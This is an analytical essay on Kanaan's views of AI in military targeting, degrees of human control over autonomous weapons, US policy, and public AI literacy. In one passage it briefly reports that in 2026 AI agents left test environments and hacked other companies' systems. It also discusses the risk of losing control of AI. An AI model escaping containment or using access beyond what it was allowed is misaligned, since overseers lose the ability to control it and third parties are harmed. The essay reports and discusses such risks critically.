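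War makes it harder for people to check a machine's work. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people would have worked on them at the same time. Early in the campaign, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. This does not establish that AI chose the school, but an officer who approves a strike on a mislabelled "military facility" has made a human decision based on false information. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

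### When the machine may decide better

The Air Force has tested software that proposes which aircraft and weapons to use against a target. In one trial, an algorithm produced a plan in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a human, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. But some of the software's plans were not viable. For example, it proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. The general who described the trial gave no error rate, and he expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

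Faster planning can also move the delay to the reviewer. If an officer needs five minutes to check a plan, producing and checking one machine-made plan takes just over five minutes, well under 16. If the software produces 20 plans and the officer checks them all, the checking alone takes 100 minutes.

The Air Force reported much better results from a later trial, in which the best software's plans were viable 97 percent of the time. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Comparing the best software with ordinary human performance favors the software, but the gap is still large. It weakens Kanaan's reason for reserving decisions for people, which is that people are good at them. If that is the only reason, it will no longer apply once machines make better decisions.

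Frank Kendall, who was Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, accepts this conclusion. Once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, he said, "let the AI do it", according to Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’*. His conditions were that the service test the system and be confident in it, that the machine start out better than a person at their best, and that operators get a lot of practice with it. He also pointed out that machines don't get tired or frightened.

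Kendall's examples are easier than the decision he has in mind, which is whether an attack would kill too many civilians for its military value. One was a rifle range with pop-up targets, where the designers know which targets a soldier should shoot. Another was his flight in an AI-controlled F-16, which climbed whenever it reached a 10,000-foot floor and then resumed its manoeuvre. The flying was impressive, but people had set the floor. With an attack, experts can disagree even afterwards about whether the military value justified the civilian deaths. Kendall's test works where someone can score the decisions, and I think he is right about many of those cases, but it is much harder to apply where no one can.

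### The case for an identifiable person

Democratic legitimacy is another reason to keep people in charge, whether or not they make better decisions than machines. *Don't Tread on Me*, a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that decisions made with AI are democratically legitimate only if they remain under identifiable human authority and people can contest them. Citizens cannot question an algorithm at a hearing or vote it out. Someone must also be able to answer Kanaan's question about due diligence.

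The paper is about civilian government, and one of its cases shows why having a person involved is not enough. Police in Florida repeatedly visited residents whom software had flagged as likely to commit crimes, until a lawsuit stopped the programme. A former officer said the policy was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". The software observed and oriented while the officers decided and acted, as in Kanaan's division of labour.

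The Stimson Center's stricter remedy would have an identifiable official review each life-altering decision and record the reasons for approving or rejecting it. Having to write down reasons makes it harder to approve everything without thinking, but an official with 86 seconds and a faulty list would be more likely to take the blame for mistakes than to prevent them. Kendall's supporters could also reply that the commander who chose to deploy a system is identifiable, even if nobody approved each shot. Requiring an identifiable person therefore doesn't settle how closely that person must be involved.

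### Degrees of control and the US rule

People can control a weapon in at least three ways, which roughly match the US definitions quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

| Form of control | What the person does | US term |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Selects the target or specific group of targets | Semi-autonomous |
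| Supervising with a veto | Watches, and can override the weapon | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Setting limits in advance | Activates the weapon within set limits, then gives no further input | Autonomous |

Kanaan's remarks support having a person approve each action. Under a veto, the machine's choice stands unless someone objects in time, so the machine makes the decision. He does not discuss vetoes or preset limits for weapons, or what to do when an incoming missile leaves no time for approval. He told Pondering AI that people must know where learning systems are suitable and where to "stick to rules", but he gave no test for telling the two situations apart.

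US policy is more permissive than Kanaan's division of tasks between machines and people. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government told a UN meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that human judgment did not require manual control of the weapon. All three forms of control can therefore be lawful. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", but that is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of weapons that select and engage targets without further input.

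The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may leave out much of the software that observes and orients. *Defining Autonomy*, from another Washington think tank, CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then cover the stage where a filter can hide a bomb or mislabel a school. Even the existing terms are in dispute. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

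The rule may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by early September. The memo stresses the chain of command and holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy law. It calls for systems that people can monitor and correct but does not use the phrase "human judgment".

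The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, completed the same month, goes into more detail. It would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The records would help investigators find out what the software had shown an operator and what it had left out. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these systems work in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

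## Why he wants the public to understand AI

Rules on human supervision and targeting records depend on lawmakers and voters who know what to ask for, and Kanaan thinks too few do. Much of what he said and did between 2019 and 2021 was about AI literacy, which means understanding what AI does well enough to use it sensibly and judge AI policy.

### The argument from convenience

Kanaan starts from how ordinary AI has become. When the host of 12 Geniuses said that people use it many times a day without noticing, Kanaan replied that AI was behind the ads they see, the news they read and often the music they hear. He suggested calling a friend and both running the same Google search, because one person's top result may be on the other's second page.

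Kanaan argues that people choose products such as Huawei phones and TikTok for their convenience when they cannot see what they are giving up. He would tell a TikTok user that the app's bunny-face filter trains an algorithm on the user's own data, and that the Chinese Communist Party gets the data and uses it to repress minorities. He called this a "gnarly argument to make" but said it was correct. He fears that if enough people choose products this way, repressive technology will dominate the world market. He has the same worry about Chinese surveillance exports. He concludes that democratic policy has to begin with educating people broadly, so that they notice what they are giving up.

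He offered no evidence that face filters had helped to repress anyone. TikTok has denied giving US users' data to the Chinese government, and the risk that Beijing could demand the data does not prove that it has used the data for repression. The example does show why such harm is hard to see, since the user enjoys the filter now and any harm falls on strangers in another country.

His argument has a gap. A user could understand all this and still keep TikTok, because one person leaving makes no difference. In 2024, without waiting for users to change their minds, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the US business or face a ban.

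### What people need to know

Kanaan wants people to understand AI, but he doesn't want everyone to become a programmer. He told 12 Geniuses that people use electricity without being electricians and microwaves without being engineers. They know enough to use both effectively, though they can still do damage with them, on purpose or by accident. In 2019 he told Accenture Federal Services that airmen needed "technological appreciation", an understanding of how the process works and what it requires. He later told AI Magazine that the most important thing was a shared understanding of what AI is, what it isn't and how it works.

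Kanaan's main point about what AI isn't is that it isn't conscious. He told Pondering AI that people expect intelligence and consciousness to go together because every advanced intelligence they had known before was also conscious. A child would not normally talk to a round piece of brown plastic, but adding plastic eyes and ears turns it into Mr. Potato Head, whom the child treats as alive.

Kanaan defines intelligence as "doing something for a purpose" and learning as changing over time in response to inputs. By this definition, an ordinary thermostat has a little intelligence. His Nest thermostat also learns, because it adjusted to his preference for 67 degrees and his absence during working hours. Neither device needs awareness to do its job.

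The definition is a warning against inferring feelings or motives from clever behaviour, though many people will find it odd to call a thermostat intelligent. The warning has become more useful since 2021, because a chatbot that writes "I understand how you feel" gives people far more reason to imagine a mind than a plastic ear does.

### Are hostile machines the wrong concern?

Kanaan said that once people put aside the ideas of machine consciousness and "evil-minded machine intent to destroy us", they can turn to the concerns that matter, which are about how people choose to use AI. He told 12 Geniuses that he highly doubted AI would ever take over and that he had more urgent worries. Existing AI, he said, would affect people for decades even if it never improved. In his book, he also rejects the idea of an "unavoidable endgame" in which AI devastates humanity, according to GCN.

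His point about consciousness does not support this lesson. A machine can do serious harm without hating anyone if it pursues a goal that conflicts with people's interests and has the means to achieve it. Kanaan's definition allows for machines that have purposes but no awareness, and such machines could still do this kind of harm even though they could not be malicious.

His point about urgency was reasonable in 2020, when the best-known language model, GPT-3, could write paragraphs but was not carrying out long computer tasks on its own. But a course that told people in 2026 not to worry about losing control of AI would be out of date. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other companies' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European investigations could open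 as early as December. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) said that the risk of AI evading human control was "once the stuff of science fiction" but had become a more pressing concern.

Kanaan was less dismissive of long-term risk than these remarks suggest. In 2021 he complained that people who study existential risk and people who build current systems avoid each other. In his account, the risk researchers see no point in talking to the engineers, and the engineers say they have to worry about tomorrow's product, not the next ten years. He wanted them to share what they know. This advice has held up better than his forecast, because the engineers who build agents now have to deal with loss of control in their ordinary work.

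### Computer languages and the 1958 Act

Kanaan's most concrete project was the Air Force's computer language initiative. The Air Force offered foreign-language aptitude tests and extra pay for fluency in the languages it needed, but it had nothing similar for programming languages. Kanaan called this a holdover from "an earlier analog age". The initiative began by asking people which computer languages they knew, how well, and what they used them for.

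More than 2,700 people had come forward to say they could program by the time of Kanaan's 2019 interview with Accenture Federal Services. By that December the number had passed 3,000, "from dentists to pilots", according to MeriTalk. The Air Force might never have considered many of them for automation projects. But they had assessed their own skills, and Kanaan said that testing would come next and that the Air Force still had to decide what proficiency meant.

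Kanaan thought AI called for a national effort like the National Defense Education Act of 1958. Congress passed the act the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and used it to fund student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. In 2021 Kanaan said that the United States would produce about 50,000 graduates with "STEM-like degrees" that year for 500,000 open jobs. The figure of 50,000 is far too low for all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In MeriTalk's account of his 2019 talk, he made the comparison for software engineering jobs, which is more plausible.

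The Act serves only part of Kanaan's aim. Congress wanted more specialists to compete with the Soviet Union. Kanaan wants specialists too, but he also wants citizens who can judge how their own government uses AI, and a defence education programme is an odd place to teach that.

### What the Accelerator's courses achieved

The AI Accelerator at MIT, which had education as one of its three aims, funded an 18-month pilot study with 230 members of the Air and Space Forces, described in MIT News' *Program teaches US Air Force personnel the fundamentals of AI*. The researchers designed separate programmes for leaders, technical developers and people who would use AI tools. In one three-day course, leaders worked in teams with autonomous robots and finished with a competition modelled on an escape room. Participants liked the hands-on work but wanted more examples from their own jobs. Some defence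 leaders had doubted that AI training was worth the time, but the study's lead author said they had changed their minds by the end.

A later workshop, held at MIT in June 2023, produced clearer numbers. Sixty leaders from the US military, other federal agencies and allied forces spent up to four days learning about AI, big data and connected devices. *Scenario-based Emerging Technologies Workshop for Military Leaders*, by Bagiati, Kennedy and colleagues, reports how they rated their own knowledge before and after.

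| Participants' own rating | Before (41 answers) | After (49 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no familiarity with AI | 61% | 22% |
| Some familiarity, up to proficient | 20% | 53% |
| Able to define AI | 69% | 98% |

These are large changes, but they measure confidence. The questionnaires did not test whether anyone's definition of AI was right, and there was no comparison group. The paper counts only 28 people who answered both times. (With 41 and 49 answers from 60 people, the true number must be at least 30.)

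The teaching has continued. Epperly and Rodriguez (2025), in *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator*, described a two-week workshop in August 2025 for 40 test pilots, technicians and other students. The Accelerator's deputy director told MIT News that the workforce had 680,000 people, so courses of this size reach very few of those who might need them.

### Who is missing

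Most people who answered the workshop questionnaires were white male officers with master's degrees. They were a selected group of military leaders, but their makeup matches Kanaan's complaint about technology in general. In 2021 he told Pondering AI that "the community can't keep looking like me". He said people assume that AI is only for engineers, who are a small group and mostly look alike.

Others cannot take an online course because they have no internet access. Kanaan joined a 70-hour hackathon for the city of Detroit. He said 40 percent of the city had no internet access and that rural communities have the same problem. In his account, the digital divide keeps these people from the education and also leaves them out of the data that systems learn from.

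Being online doesn't guarantee good teaching either. Jobs for the Future's *AI Usage in Education is Growing, But Gaps in Guidance Persist* (2026) reported that US learners were still more likely to learn about AI from friends, family and social media than from schools or training providers. For those who learn from social media, algorithms select what they see.

Kanaan predicted that the future "rock stars in tech" would be teachers, sociologists, dancers, artists, psychologists and parents. A psychologist could help people cope with technological change, and a conservationist could use computer vision to follow lions across the savanna. He had explained why in 2019, saying that programming was becoming less rigid and that ethics and philosophy would matter more. He was right about programming, since people can now get working software by describing what they want in ordinary English.

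But most of his examples are about using AI, and using it gives people little say over what others build. A sociologist who arrives after the police have bought their cameras can only criticise the purchase. A sociologist would have more influence while the police were choosing companies and requesting bids, which is where Kanaan's own list of due diligence checks begins.

### Does AI literacy change what people do?

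There is little direct evidence that understanding AI changes how people use it or what they think about laws. *Learning AI Without a STEM Background* (2026) examined a year-long programme for adult learners and undergraduates from outside science and engineering. The study looked at their confidence with AI concepts and their ability to reason about ethical trade-offs. Both are worth teaching, but someone can gain them and still never check a chatbot's answer or change their mind about a law.

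AI training did not fully protect the doctors in the experiment on automation bias. ChatGPT's errors still lowered their scores. The training may have helped, but the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

People already have views on AI policy. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, summarised an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults that September. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The published results do not compare people who know more about AI with people who know less, so they cannot show whether education would change these opinions.

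Both ignorance and distrust seem to be obstacles to good policy. Thirty-nine percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and teaching them about neural networks won't change that. Understanding matters more when voters have to choose between ways of reaching a goal they share. "Human control" of a weapon can mean approving each target or only setting limits in advance, and a voter who doesn't know the difference can't tell which one a politician is promising.

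### Whose job is it?

Even an informed user can do little alone when AI services give wrong election information. A US nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned a test of seven AI services before the November 2026 midterms. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent of cases, the answer could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

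Accuracy varied more by service than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The companies responded in an NPR report by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

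In the AP-NORC poll, 12 percent of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to find out how to vote. If each of them asked one question and the October sample was typical, about seven in every 1,000 adults would get an answer that could mislead them.

With AI literacy, those seven would know that chatbots make mistakes, but they wouldn't know that this answer was wrong. They would have to check with the election office, which would make the chatbot unnecessary. The company, however, can correct the answer for everyone. AI literacy helps even less when people ask in Spanish. Their questions got a refusal, an error or no answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

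Voluntary efforts by companies have not been enough. Schaul and Duncan analysed more than 3,000 voter guides that six chatbots produced for addresses across the United States (*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply reliable election information, yet ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

Kanaan's comparison with electricity also supports putting more of the burden on companies and regulators. People can use a socket safely mainly because of wiring codes, circuit breakers and trained electricians. They need to know a few simple rules, but nobody expects them to inspect the wiring.

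Kanaan reasonably replies that somebody has to write the codes. Officials who don't understand AI will write bad rules or buy bad systems, and too many government decision-makers lack even a basic understanding of AI, according to GCN's review of his book. Voters, too, need to know enough to notice when a legislator weakens a rule. Kanaan also wants companies to face heavy damages if they cannot show due diligence.

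His slogan that "AI is for everyone" gives little guidance on how to spend a limited education budget. The money should go first to training the officials who write the rules for AI systems, buy them and inspect them. A police department's buyer who knows to ask for error rates by demographic group can protect thousands of people who have never taken a course on AI.
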